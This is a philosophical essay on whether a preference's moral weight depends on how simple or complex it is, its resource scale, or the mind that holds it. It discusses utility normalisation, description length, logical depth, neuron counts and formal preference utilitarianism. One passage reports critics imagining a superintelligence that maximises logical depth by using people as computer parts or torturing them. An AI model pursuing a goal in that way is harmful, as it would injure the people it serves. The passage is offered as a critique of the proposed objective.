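# Whether Some Preferences Weigh More Than Others Because They Are Simple, Complex, Small or Large

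## What it means for one preference to weigh more than another

The moral weight of a preference is how much its satisfaction counts when it conflicts with other preferences. Suppose there are three agents. The first wants there to be at least one paperclip in the world. The second wants as many paperclips as possible; writers on artificial intelligence call this agent a paperclip maximizer. The third is a human being, who wants health, friends, interesting work, a just society, music and much else. If satisfying preferences is morally good, does it matter that the paperclip agents want something simple and the human wants something complicated? Does it matter that one paperclip would satisfy the first agent, while no number would be enough for the maximizer?

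Few works address these questions directly. Most of the relevant arguments appear in papers, essays and forum discussions about other topics, and some positions are reconstructions from what authors have written about related problems.

### Preferences in conflict

These questions arise mainly within preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies the preferences of all agents, added together. Hedonistic utilitarianism, an older view, counts only happiness and suffering. An agent has a preference when it wants the world to be one way rather than another, whether or not it would ever know the outcome. For example, an agent may want paperclips to exist on planets it will never visit. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the everyday example of a friend who leaves a private diary on the shelf while she showers. Reading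 it violates her preference even if she never finds out. Tomasik leans towards counting such preferences, though he admits to some doubt and notes that people disagree. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will find little at stake in whether distant paperclips exist.

Everyone else needs weights as soon as two agents want incompatible things. Tomasik suggests that nothing matters in a universe without life. If we add one inhabitant, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, there is a sense in which the right thing to do is to stack dominoes. No weighing is necessary because no other preference competes with his. Tomasik then adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. Now any outcome frustrates somebody, and we can't decide what to do by simply satisfying preferences until we know how much each one counts. Tomasik supposes that Dorothy holds her view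 twice as strongly as Chris holds his, gives it twice the consideration, and concludes that the towers should not go up.

Strength is only one possible basis for weighting preferences. Tomasik also considers what agents would pay, which favours the rich, and what they could obtain by bargaining, which favours the powerful and leaves out animals and babies unless someone with power cares about them. Counting every individual equally sounds fairer, but without a common measure of satisfaction it is unclear what "equally" means. Weighting by the capabilities of brains requires deciding how much more the more capable brains should count. Tomasik warns that without any such weighting, plants and bacteria might dominate the sum. For the three agents, two other bases matter, namely how complicated the thing wanted is and how much of the world it would use up.

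### Utility functions and their arbitrary units

Saying that Dorothy wants something twice as strongly as Chris does assumes that strengths of preference are quantities and that two people's strengths lie on the same scale. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted the first assumption. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their worry with a choice between tea and coffee. If you choose tea, an observer learns that you rank it higher, but it is unclear what could show that you want it twice as much.

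John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard reply in 1944, using choices between lotteries. Their method was a simpler version of an idea that Frank Ramsey had worked out in 1926 and von Neumann had rediscovered. For the paperclip maximizer, we can assign a utility of 0 to a world with no paperclips and 1 to a world with a million. We then offer the agent either 500,000 paperclips for certain or a lottery that yields a million with some probability and otherwise none, and vary the probability until the agent is indifferent. That probability is the utility of 500,000 paperclips, whether it is one half or one fifth. To measure a world outside the range from 0 to 1, we make it one of the lottery's prizes. If the agent is indifferent between a million paperclips for certain and an even chance of two million or none, two million has a utility of 2.

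A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, outcomes with more paperclips get higher numbers, but how far apart the numbers are depends on the agent's attitude to gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists whenever preferences meet certain consistency conditions. For instance, the agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not run in a circle.

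They also proved that the function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are conventional. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68. A 20-degree day is "twice as hot" as a 10-degree day in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so the ratio reflects nothing about the weather. Similarly, if *U* represents an agent's preferences, so does *xU* + *y* for any positive number *x* and any number *y*.

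This freedom is harmless when one agent chooses for itself, because every version of the function ranks its options the same way, but it causes serious problems when we add up different agents' utilities. If Chris has a utility of 1 when the towers go up and 0 when they do not, and Dorothy has the reverse, the totals tie. But 0 and 2 represent Dorothy's preferences just as well as 0 and 1, and so do 0 and 1/2. The first change makes Dorothy win and the second makes Chris win, without changing any choice either of them would make.

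The arbitrary zero matters less than the arbitrary unit. Adding 10 to both of Dorothy's numbers raises both totals by 10, so the comparison stays the same as long as the same agents exist in every outcome. If a choice affects who exists, the zero matters too. The result also depends on the units used for Dorothy and Chris. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, establishing a natural zero for utility, as physicists did for temperature, would require an argument that a rational agent's ranking should contain a privileged option with zero utility. Such an argument would make ratios meaningful within Dorothy's own scale but would leave open how her unit compares with Chris's.

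Moral weight enters the sum at exactly the same place as the unit. Suppose the value of an outcome is

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two agents' utilities and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of their preferences. Doubling *w*₂ has the same effect as leaving it alone and doubling every number in *U*₂. So the claim that a simple preference deserves twice the weight of a complex one has no definite content until someone has said how to put the two utility functions on a common scale. A rule for doing that is a normalisation.

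Tomasik says he would weigh preferences by intensity, meaning how strongly an agent wants something, as distinct from how much of it the agent wants. A person may desperately want one paperclip, or mildly want a galaxy of them. An obvious alternative is to set each agent's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 100. Under this rule, an agent whose only possible outcomes are eating 62 cookies or eating 63 would move from 0 to 100 with the extra cookie. For someone else, the same distance separates days of torture followed by death from a fulfilling life. Tomasik doubts that the two gaps should count equally.

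### Four things that "complex" and "large" can describe

If we leave intensity aside for now, someone who calls a preference complex or large could be describing any of at least four things: its content, the mind that holds it, the state of the world that would satisfy it, or the resources needed to bring that state about. This division is a reconstruction, but examples show that a preference can be complex or large in one of these senses and not in another.

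The content of a preference is what the agent wants. A preference for as many paperclips as possible has simple content. A person's wishes, taken together, have complex content, at least if no short formula generates the whole list.

The complexity of a preference is separate from the complexity of the mind that holds it. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature, and is willing to give its preference an extremely tiny weight. He thinks it would be better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. A digital thermostat is much more complicated than a bond between two atoms, and he finds it plausible that its extra parts add moral weight, as an animal's extra complexity does. These judgments don't show that simple preferences count for little, because a thermostat has a simple mechanism as well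 as a simple preference (what it "wants" is a single number), and either could explain our lack of concern for it.

A better test uses a complex mind with a simple aim, such as Tomasik's example of conscious aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. He holds that a preference utilitarian would care, to some degree, about their achieving it, and adds that some human values seem to him no less absurd. The paperclip maximizer can also be of this type, because an agent could use a vast and subtle intelligence to make paperclips.

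The state of the world that satisfies a simple preference can be intricate. Deep ecologists, whom Tomasik also mentions, may want nature left untouched even if nobody is there to see it. That preference takes four or five words to state, but the state that satisfies it includes every organism in a forest. The maximizer's ideal world, by contrast, is extremely monotonous.

Lastly, resource scale is how much matter, energy or money it takes to satisfy a preference fully. The agent who wants at least one paperclip has a satiable preference, one that limited resources can satisfy fully. The maximizer's preference is not satiable, and neither is the aliens', since pi has no last digit. A large resource scale implies nothing about the size of the mind, because a very crude machine could have the maximizer's goal.

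### Description length

Of these four, the content of a preference is the hardest to measure. The usual proposal, from the theory of computation, is to use its description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it in a given language. Li and Vitányi (2019), in *Preliminaries*, explain the idea without reference to computers. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest description that picks it out.

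Two strings of a thousand binary digits can require programs of very different lengths to print them. If a string is "10" repeated five hundred times, the Python instruction `print('10'*500)` produces it, and at eight bits per character the instruction's 15 characters take up 120 bits. If a string records a thousand tosses of a fair coin, it almost certainly has no pattern that a program could exploit, so any program that prints it must contain the whole record in some form, which takes about a thousand bits. Most strings are of this second kind. *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (Nannen, 2003) shows, by counting the available programs, that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

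Description length is not computable. Even when we have a good short program, there are always shorter candidates that we cannot rule out, because we do not know whether they would ever finish running or what they would output. A program that works therefore shows only that the description length is no greater than its own. Description length also depends on the reference language, which is the programming language in which we write the description. Nannen explains that changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which does not depend on the string. People disagree about whether this limit is reassuring when the things described are short.

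Nannen also reports that Ray Solomonoff developed the measure in 1964 for use as a simplicity prior. In its modern form, this prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. The prior is a rule about what to believe, and turning it into a rule about whose preferences matter takes a further step.

A preference is not a string, so the measure needs adapting. One natural way (again a reconstruction) is to define the description length of a preference as the length of the shortest program that takes a complete description of a world and returns the agent's utility for it.

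### Simplicity and scale give different orders

In the case of the paperclip agents, every program must begin by recognising and counting paperclips, and this shared part is surely the longest. If the count is *n*, the program for an agent who wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one equally, only has to return `n` (one character). The program for an agent who wants at least one returns `n>=1` (four characters), which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two preferences are about equally simple in content, and the maximizer's is if anything simpler, but they differ enormously in resource scale.

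Another agent wants at least 7,203,518,664 paperclips, so its program ends with `n>=7203518664`. The number takes 33 binary digits to write, so unless it has some hidden pattern that allows a shorter description, this preference is some thirty bits longer than the maximizer's. Yet it requires far less steel. At a gram per paperclip, about 7,200 tonnes would satisfy it fully. Length also doesn't grow steadily with the number of paperclips wanted. "At least ten billion" requires more steel than "at least 7,203,518,664" but has a shorter description, because ten billion is a round number.

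Wanting at least one paperclip and wanting as many as possible are similarly simple preferences, while wanting at least 7,203,518,664 is more complex. Ranked by the resources they require, the first two are at opposite ends and the third is in between. Someone who feels that the maximizer's preference should count for less than a human being's may be reacting to its simplicity or to its greed. Only the objection to simplicity also applies to an agent who wants a single paperclip. The comparison with human preferences doesn't help separate the two objections, since human preferences are complex and may also take many resources to satisfy.

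### The steel case

A conflict between a modest preference and an unlimited one is easier to study when the two are about equally simple. Suppose there are no paperclips or staples yet, but there is enough steel to make exactly 1,000,000 items in any mix of the two. One agent wants at least one paperclip to exist, another wants as many staples as possible, and neither cares about anything else.

The example uses staples because the two agents would hardly conflict if the second wanted as many paperclips as possible. Turning all the steel into paperclips would be ideal for that agent, and the first paperclip would completely satisfy the other. No weights would be needed, just as none were when Chris had the universe to himself. With staples, each agent's best outcome excludes the other's. Making the first paperclip means making one fewer staple, and any more paperclips would use up steel without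 benefiting either agent. So only two outcomes are worth considering: a million staples and no paperclip, or 999,999 staples and one paperclip.

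## The view that complex preferences weigh more

The best argument for giving complex preferences more weight starts from the number of simple ones. If a thermostat has a preference, so do many other things in the same thin sense. Tomasik asks whether a computer prefers to run its computations, whether gravity prefers to pull a ball down, and whether a knee prefers to jerk when a hammer taps it. He thinks the word "prefer" properly applies to agents, especially conscious ones, but he treats the boundary as a matter of degree. This creates a problem because preferences with any weight above zero can outweigh the rest if there are enough of them. Tomasik raises the possibility that microscopic processes resembling thermostats would dominate the moral sum.

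### Thermostats and the problem of numbers

By Tomasik's comparison with the shivering mouse, a thermostat's preference can have at most one ten-millionth of the weight of the mouse's. A quarter-litre glass of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ bonds between atoms. If each bond had that maximum weight, the water would outweigh more than 10¹⁸ mice. For the glass to count for less than one mouse, each bond would need less than 6 × 10⁻²⁶ of the weight of the mouse's preference.

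Tomasik thinks complexity adds weight. He describes animals and people as very complicated thermostats that use sensors and actions to keep themselves in a stable state, and whose complexity includes thoughts, feelings and memories. But if weight grows in proportion to the number of parts, a mouse's preferences weigh only as much as those of the same number of separate parts. Since far more of the world's parts are outside animals than inside them, simple things would still dominate. To prevent this, weight must grow faster than the number of parts, or there must be a threshold below which preferences count for nothing.

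Tomasik allows that we could require some minimum of thought, feeling and memory before an agent's preferences counted at all. This threshold would exclude the glass of water and thermostats, but the argument from numbers would then be no reason to give a human's complicated wish more weight than a mouse's simple one.

Uncertainty about the rule also weakens the protection it offers. Suppose someone is 99% confident that thermostats have negligible weight, but gives a 1% chance to the view that a thermostat's preference counts as much as a mouse's. Ten million thwarted thermostats then have an expected weight of at least 100,000 mice. (This assumes that we can average over moral views on a common scale, which raises the problem of units again.)

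Even without these difficulties, the argument would be about the complexity of the preference's holder, not the complexity of the preference itself. If a digital thermostat's display and buttons add weight to its preference, they do so without changing what it prefers.

### Complex content

A commenter in an online debate about eating meat argued that preferences carry moral weight when their content is complex. Paperclip maximizers, search engines and programs that model molecules all maximize something simple, the commenter argued, so their preferences carry no moral weight, while humans and fish pursue extremely complex sets of preferences that do. The commenter thought the machinery pursuing the preferences made no difference. If a person's brain were replaced with a search algorithm that found whichever movements best satisfied that person's original preferences, the commenter would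 respect the result as much as the original human, even if it showed no sign of pain.

Another participant turned this into a rule that a being's preferences count according to how complex they are, with a cut-off somewhere above the thermostat. The rule didn't fit the commenter's other judgments. The commenter had also expressed doubts about fish because they show little evidence of solving problems or of empathy with one another. The other participant replied that a program could have robust preferences without empathy and without being able to solve most problems, and asked why either would matter if complexity is what counts. The commenter then apologised for mentioning complexity and said that the content of the preferences made the difference.

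The commenter then tentatively proposed that preferences matter when they belong to a being that would, on reflection, care about others like itself and like us. The commenter took altruism in mice as some evidence that they qualify, but not a bee's loyalty to its own colony. A paperclip maximizer that also cared about other agents would qualify too, and we should then be willing to cater to its wish for paperclips. Complexity therefore doesn't explain the commenter's judgments, since the wish for paperclips is just as simple in this maximizer as in an ordinary one, yet the commenter would honour it only in the maximizer that cares about others.

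A more direct objection, though a reconstruction, starts with an agent that wants a thousand paperclips laid in a row, each pointing left or right according to one particular record of a thousand coin tosses. Any description of this preference has to include the record, so it is about a thousand bits longer than the description of a preference for the same row with the paperclips pointing either way. It is hard to believe that the extra bits make the preference matter more.

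Some of the weightiest preferences seem simple, such as the wish of a child with a burned hand for the pain to stop. A defender of complexity could reply that "pain" is a short description only in English, and that a program able to recognise pain in a physical description of a brain might be very long. That may be right, but a wish for the pain to continue would need nearly the same program, and so would a sadist's wish for someone else to feel it. These wishes would have similar description lengths, yet most people would give them very different weights.

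The complexity of value thesis, which writers on artificial intelligence often defend, doesn't imply that complex preferences weigh more, though it can sound as if it does. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* defines the thesis as the claim that the things we care about don't compress down to one simple rule or a few. Its main practical use is to warn people who want to build an AI that acts on human values not to underestimate how complicated those values are, and so how hard the task is. The thesis is about how hard human preferences are to specify, so someone can accept it and still think that a human's preferences and a paperclip maximizer's have equal weight, or that only happiness matters.

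An example in the same essay is a problem for anyone who does want to derive weight from complexity. An alien has all the values of a typical human plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium" (matter arranged to produce pleasure and nothing else), which he cares about far more than all the rest. While that goal is out of reach, he behaves much like anyone else. If he could pass his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become very simple. The essay uses him to show that complex values can lead to simple futures. But because his values are at least as complex as a human's, a rule that weighted agents by the complexity of everything they want would give him at least as much weight as a human, even though he cares mostly about one monotonous thing.

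### Complex minds

Perhaps the mind that has the preference deserves extra weight. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for favouring minds with "higher faculties" in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination are better in kind than bodily ones. His evidence was that people who know both would not give up the higher kind for any quantity of the lower, and he concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig.

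Mill was comparing pleasures and ways of life, so his argument applies only partly to preferences. It might show that satisfying Socrates' wish to do philosophy achieves more than satisfying a pig's wish for mud. But if Socrates and the pig both want to eat the same apple, Socrates' wish hardly involves his higher faculties, and Mill gives no reason to prefer it to the pig's.

A newer proposal would always give Socrates the advantage, because it multiplies an animal's interests by the number of neurons in its brain. An average human has about 86 billion neurons and an average chicken about 220 million, so each unit of human welfare would count about 390 times as much as a chicken's. The proposal is attractive because neurons can, at least in principle, be counted, and the resulting order of species roughly matches many people's intuitions. Adam Shriver of the research organisation Rethink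 Priorities argued against using neuron counts as the only measure of moral weight, but he granted in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* that they are a clear improvement on ignoring animals' interests altogether.

One argument for using neuron counts to measure moral weight is that more neurons mean more intelligence, and that intelligence adds moral weight. Rethink Priorities doubts both steps. How much information a brain can process also depends on the connections between its neurons, the distances between them, how fast they conduct signals and how soon each neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains. And hardly anyone thinks the pain of children or of people with cognitive impairments matters less because they would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even make pain easier to bear, since a person can tell herself it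 will soon be over.

Defenders of neuron counts may instead say that more neurons produce more consciousness, or more intense pleasure and pain. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In one study, a region of the cortex was thicker in subjects who were more sensitive to pain, but other studies have found more pain in subjects whose pain-associated brain areas had less volume. Hundreds of imaging experiments have not produced a reliable way to identify pain from a brain scan in all relevant conditions. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

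It is more plausible that abilities relevant to welfare require some minimum number of neurons. To feel pain, for instance, an animal probably needs some representation of its body, some way to register intensity and some link to behaviour. But bees, with relatively few neurons, can recognise objects across senses, think flexibly and play. It makes more sense to test an animal for such abilities than to infer them from its neuron count. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends using neuron counts only as one of many inputs to an overall score.

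A forum commenter later fitted a curve to the estimates of animals' capacity for welfare in the book that came out of the project, and found that neuron count raised to the power of 0.188 reproduces them fairly well. So neuron counts may predict moral weight after all, if moral weight rises much more slowly than neuron count. Humans have 390 times as many neurons as chickens, but on this curve only about three times the capacity for welfare. One possible explanation is that the estimates depend on how many cognitive abilities an animal has, and that animals with more neurons tend to have more of these abilities. Neuron count would then be a sign of the abilities, which is close to what Rethink Priorities had said.

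Most of this evidence is about experience, and it is unclear how much of it applies to preferences. The same doubt arises about counting computation instead of cells, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does in the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*. He estimates very roughly that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and compares this with the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, a large AI model. If computation is a loose measure of the amount of experience or of moral weight, he says, the training run corresponds to something like 10,000 years of human experience. He warns against relying too heavily on these figures.

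Computation seems a more natural measure of how much a mind experiences than of how much it wants. (This is a reconstruction; Carlsmith's calculation treats experience and moral weight together.) If a paperclip maximizer doubles its processors, it will plan better and, if it is conscious, may experience more. But it will still want the same thing, and there is no obvious sense in which it will want it twice as much. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes the view of some philosophers that an entity can merit moral consideration for its preferences and goals even if it isn't conscious. If they are right, weighing such an entity's preferences by how much it experiences could be badly wrong.

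Tomasik connects neurons with preferences by comparing a decision to an election in which neurons and larger parts of the brain vote for different actions. If 55% of the votes are for staying up to write a comment and 45% are for going to sleep, the preference for staying up is weak. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a landslide. He adds that the number of voters also matters, and that it is very large in the scalding water case. If he is right, only the neurons that take part in the decision matter, so a large brain can still have faint preferences with little weight. But if a paperclip maximizer had a vast mind devoted to a single aim, that aim would win every election by a landslide with an enormous turnout, so someone who wants complexity to count against the maximizer can't rely on the complexity of its mind.

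### Complex outcomes

On this view, a preference weighs more when what it would bring about is more complex. Many people are glad when someone takes pleasure in a symphony but uneasy when a wire in the brain produces the same pleasure. One explanation is that our morality relies on a rough sense of complexity, and the wire is too simple to be worth much. Complexity also doesn't add up like an ordinary sum, because an exact copy of something adds very little to the description of the whole. Even an infinite number of identical dust specks in identical eyes might therefore amount to less than one long episode of torture.

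But people want others to be happy for particular reasons, which happen to be complicated. Nobody cares whether a person is happy because the numbers of red and black cars she passed on the way to work have a prime number as their greatest common divisor. Making the condition more elaborate wouldn't make the happiness any better. On this reading, complexity results from what humans value, but they don't value it for its own sake.

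Description length also fails as a measure of value for random strings, which have the greatest description length possible for their size but no evident value. The same is true of a hot gas, their physical equivalent. Szabo (1994) points out in *Measuring Complexity* that describing a hot gas exactly takes a great many bits, as does describing the DNA of a California condor. If description length measured value, burning a library would make it more valuable, because the position of every smoke particle would take more bits to record than the books did.

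Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is meant to distinguish the condor from the gas. The logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. The three cases below show how this works.

| String | Shortest program | Running time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million ones | Very short: print "1" a million times | Little more than the time to print | Low |
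| A million random digits | About as long as the string: print this list | Little more than the time to print | Low |
| The first million digits of pi | Short: calculate pi | Much longer, because it must work out every digit | High |

A program could also print the digits of pi quickly from a list, but that program would be more than three million bits long. Depth depends on the running time of the shortest program, so the list doesn't count. (The full definition also admits programs slightly longer than the shortest, by a margin that someone has to choose.) Bennett proved that a quick process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result known as the "slow growth law". Condor DNA is deep because it is the product of millions of years of natural selection, while no similar process produced the arrangement of the gas.

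Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, build a moral theory on this idea. They treat logical depth as a measure of "organized complexity", and hold that we should preserve it, increase it and support whatever does either. The theory explains why it is worse to destroy the last copy of a book than one of a hundred, and why members of an endangered species deserve special care. They intend it to apply to any agent, including robots and extraterrestrials.

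Treating copies this way is less attractive when the copies are people. Two identical books have hardly more depth than one, so if we maximize the depth of the world as a whole, a second, identical person would add almost nothing. Vidal and Delahaye mention this "global" goal alongside others, such as adding up the depth of each component separately, and don't choose between them. They also admit that their theory, strictly applied, would at first sight value a genius more than an average person. They respond that equal rights for all humans seem most compatible with democracy and social efficiency. Even if they are right, this bases equality on how societies work, and the genius still ranks higher by depth.

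Logical depth is not computable, although Vidal and Delahaye hope that approximations will be good enough. Szabo raises a more basic objection. He argues that logical depth objectively measures the work needed to produce a thing, not its value. The last California condor would be far harder to replace than the billionth cow, but someone who needs a meal or a jacket is better off with the cow. In his view, calling a thing valuable because it took a lot of work to produce repeats the mistake of Marx's labour theory of value.

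A forum post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, proposed a goal for an all-powerful machine that was meant to preserve humanity without anyone having to specify human values. The machine would maximize *D*(*u*/*h*) / *D*(*u*), where *D*(*u*) is the depth of a description of the universe and *D*(*u*/*h*) is its depth for a program that already has a record of human history. Critics asked why the machine wouldn't replace human brains with devices for solving logic puzzles. The author replied that this would also increase *D*(*u*), and so lower the ratio. The critics then suggested that the machine might use people as parts of a giant computer, or torture them if pain made them think frantically and so produce more depth.

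One critic gave a much smaller example, in which two futures differ only in that someone stubs a toe in one of them. There is no reason to expect the formula to rank the future without the stubbed toe higher. The author replied that the aim was to keep humanity in existence, which stubbed toes do not threaten. This is a fair defence of a safety measure, but the objection is serious for a theory of moral weight, because such a theory has to count preferences like the wish not to stub one's toe.

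After several corrections, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* proposed a new formula for the machine to maximize, *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*), which is roughly the amount of computation that the record of human history saves in producing *u*. Another difficulty, raised in the discussion of that proposal, is that a machine with this goal would miss the best outcome if that outcome turned out to be simple, and therefore shallow.

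On both proposals, deep things also have value whether or not anyone wants them. Tomasik's aliens, who want to compute as many digits of pi as possible, would produce something deep, and this would give Vidal and Delahaye a reason to welcome the result. But Vidal and Delahaye would have the same reason if no one wanted the digits and an unattended computer produced them.

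## The view that simple preferences weigh more

Hardly anyone argues outright that a simple preference matters more than a complex one. The view usually comes from the simplicity prior, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its description. People apply such priors to hypotheses about what an agent wants and which moral theory is correct. In both cases, the prior affects how confident they are in a hypothesis, which is different from how much something matters. A few people have also used a simplicity prior to measure how much something matters, and only this use would rank preferences morally.

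### From belief to weight

Suppose a machine turns all the wire it gets into paperclips. It may want to make as many paperclips as possible, or as many as possible before 2100. Say these goals take 20 and 23 bits to describe (realistic figures would be much larger, but only the difference matters), and the machine has so far behaved exactly as either goal would require. The prior gives the goals probabilities in the ratio of 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻²³, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the simpler one. If there are no other candidates, the simpler goal has probability 8/9.

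These odds describe our uncertainty about the machine's goal. If it stops on 1 January 2100, we learn that it had the 23-bit goal all along, and we have no reason to think its preference should have counted for an eighth as much as the other would have. The odds also no longer matter if we know that one machine has the 20-bit goal and another has the 23-bit goal. To favour the machine with the simpler goal, we would need a separate moral premise, for instance that a preference's weight halves with each extra bit.

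That premise (a reconstruction) has extreme consequences. The program `n>=1` is three characters longer than `n`, or 24 bits at eight bits per character. An agent who wants at least one paperclip would therefore have about one 17-millionth the weight of an agent who wants as many as possible. A more compact language would narrow this gap. But human preferences surely take at least 33 bits more to describe than a maximizer's, which is enough for one maximizer's preferences to outweigh those of all eight billion people combined.

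We could instead make a preference's weight inversely proportional to the length of its description, so that a description a thousand times as long gives a thousandth of the weight. This penalizes long descriptions less steeply, but the simplicity prior no longer supports it, and it's hard to see what else would.

### Simple moral theories

Many people find simplicity attractive in a moral theory. A hedonistic utilitarian needs only one rule for every case, to maximize pleasure minus pain, while someone who believes in several separate duties has to keep adjusting them. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man into its path. We might forbid this because it uses the man's body to stop the trolley, but that reason might not apply if he lives in a heavy metal crate. The crate would stop the trolley, and he would die only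 because the crate moved.

Even if simplicity is a reason to believe a moral theory, a simple theory needn't give simple preferences more weight. Suppose "all agents' preferences count equally" takes 20 bits to state, "only human preferences count" takes 23, and both fit our moral judgments equally well. The odds are again 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter theory. If we can average over moral theories at all, the paperclip maximizer's preference has an expected weight of 8/9 of a human's. If the human-only theory were three bits shorter instead, the figure would be 1/9. The simplicity of wanting paperclips has no effect on either result. If anything, simplicity counts against a theory that weights preferences by their simplicity, because a full statement of it must include a definition of description length and a choice of language.

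Simplicity can't select a moral theory by itself. "Nothing matters" is shorter than any version of utilitarianism. "There should be as many paperclips as possible" is probably shorter than a rule about pleasure, since recognising bent wire is easier than recognising pleasure in a physical description of a brain. We reject these theories because they conflict with our judgments about cases, much as physicists reject simple theories that conflict with observations.

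How much simplicity should count depends on what a moral theory is supposed to describe. If it describes what people care about, the complexity of value thesis is a reason to expect a long theory, because natural selection shaped our desires and had no tendency to make them easy to summarise. If there are moral truths that don't depend on humans, they might be as simple as the laws of physics, though no experiment could confirm this.

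### Inferring preferences from physical structure

The step from belief to weight is easier to defend if there is no fact about what an agent wants beyond the best interpretation of the agent. No discovery could then replace the odds of 8 to 1. Oesterheld (2018) takes roughly this position in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. He wants to define preference utilitarianism mathematically for a purely physical world. Earlier formal versions start from a list of agents and their utility functions, but a physical description of the world doesn't include one.

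Oesterheld uses cellular automata to keep the physics simple. A cellular automaton is a world made of cells, such as the squares of a grid, each in one of a limited number of states. A fixed rule determines the next state of the whole world from the present one. A "structure" is any finite set of cells together with their states, so a brain, half a brain, a rock and a patch of empty space are all structures. A utility function assigns a number to each entire history of the world.

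What does a given structure want? Oesterheld compares the problem to studying a very odd organism. We could put it in different environments and see what it tends to increase. But disorder increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so an increase in disorder wouldn't show that the organism wants it. We would also hesitate to credit it with a goal that was very complicated or specific. Bayes' theorem captures both cautions:

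*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*)

Here *s* is the structure at a particular time and *u* is a utility function. Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose the structure to maximize *u*. *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that aim would pick this structure. *P*(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure. He suggests using Solomonoff's simplicity prior for *P*(*u*) and does not intend this prior to exclude "evil" or "banal" goals. *P*(*s*) is the overall probability of the structure.

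The goal of disorder scores badly because countless structures promote it equally well, so a chooser who wanted disorder would be very unlikely to pick this one. A goal tailored to the structure scores badly if it takes many bits to describe. For the wire-bending machine, *P*(*s* | *u*) and *P*(*s*) are the same for both goals, so the odds of 8 to 1 come from the prior alone.

The penalty for tailored goals may be too weak, though this objection is a reconstruction. In a world where each cell can be blank or filled, a chooser indifferent to a patch of 100 by 100 cells would leave it entirely blank with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A chooser who wanted it blank would almost certainly leave it blank, and we could describe that goal, including the patch's size, position and time, in perhaps a few hundred bits. The formula therefore overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that a blank patch has a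 preference for being blank over the hypothesis that it has no preference. Oesterheld himself warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. Nobody can compute the formula, so this result is difficult to check.

The welfare of a structure *s* in a history *h* is the sum, over all utility functions *u*, of *P*(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*). Oesterheld calls this expected utility, but he thinks there is no actual utility for it to estimate, because only the structure exists. The probabilities are therefore moral weights. If the wire-bending machine makes paperclips that will last until 2150, the simpler goal gets 8/9 of the weight in its welfare and the other goal gets 1/9.

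### Why simple-valued agents gain little

Whether agents with simple goals count for more than agents with complex ones depends on a footnote in the paper, where Oesterheld treats utility functions as competing hypotheses, so that their probabilities add up to 1 for every structure. If one machine's structure fits only a 20-bit goal and another's fits only a 23-bit goal, the prior of the more complex goal is eight times smaller, but so is the *P*(*s*) by which we divide, and each goal ends up with a probability of 1. A human brain may fit an enormous number of slightly different and very complicated utility functions, each with a tiny probability, but these probabilities still add up to 1.

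Without the division by *P*(*s*), the machine with the simpler goal would count eight times as much. Oesterheld also mentions an intermediate option, which is to assess the probability of each utility function separately, as a doctor does with diseases. A patient may have several diseases or none, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. Simple goals would then start with an advantage, but strong evidence could still bring the probability of a complex goal close to 1.

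Even in the version Oesterheld adopts, simple goals keep a small advantage. Constant utility functions, which give every history the same number, represent not caring. Oesterheld relies on them to receive the probability for rocks and other meaningless structures. They also receive some of the probability for agents, and more when the agent's goal is complex.

Suppose that the only alternative to each machine's goal is indifference, which takes 10 bits to describe. We can measure the evidence in bits too, with each extra bit doubling the ratio of the structure's probability given the goal to its probability given indifference. With 10 bits of evidence, the odds that the machine has the 20-bit goal are 2¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 to 1. For the 23-bit goal, they are 1 to 8.

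| Evidence for the goal | Weight of the 20-bit goal | Weight of the 23-bit goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.8 |
| 10 bits | 50% | 11% | 4.5 |
| 15 bits | 97% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 20 bits | 99.9% | 99.2% | 1.01 |

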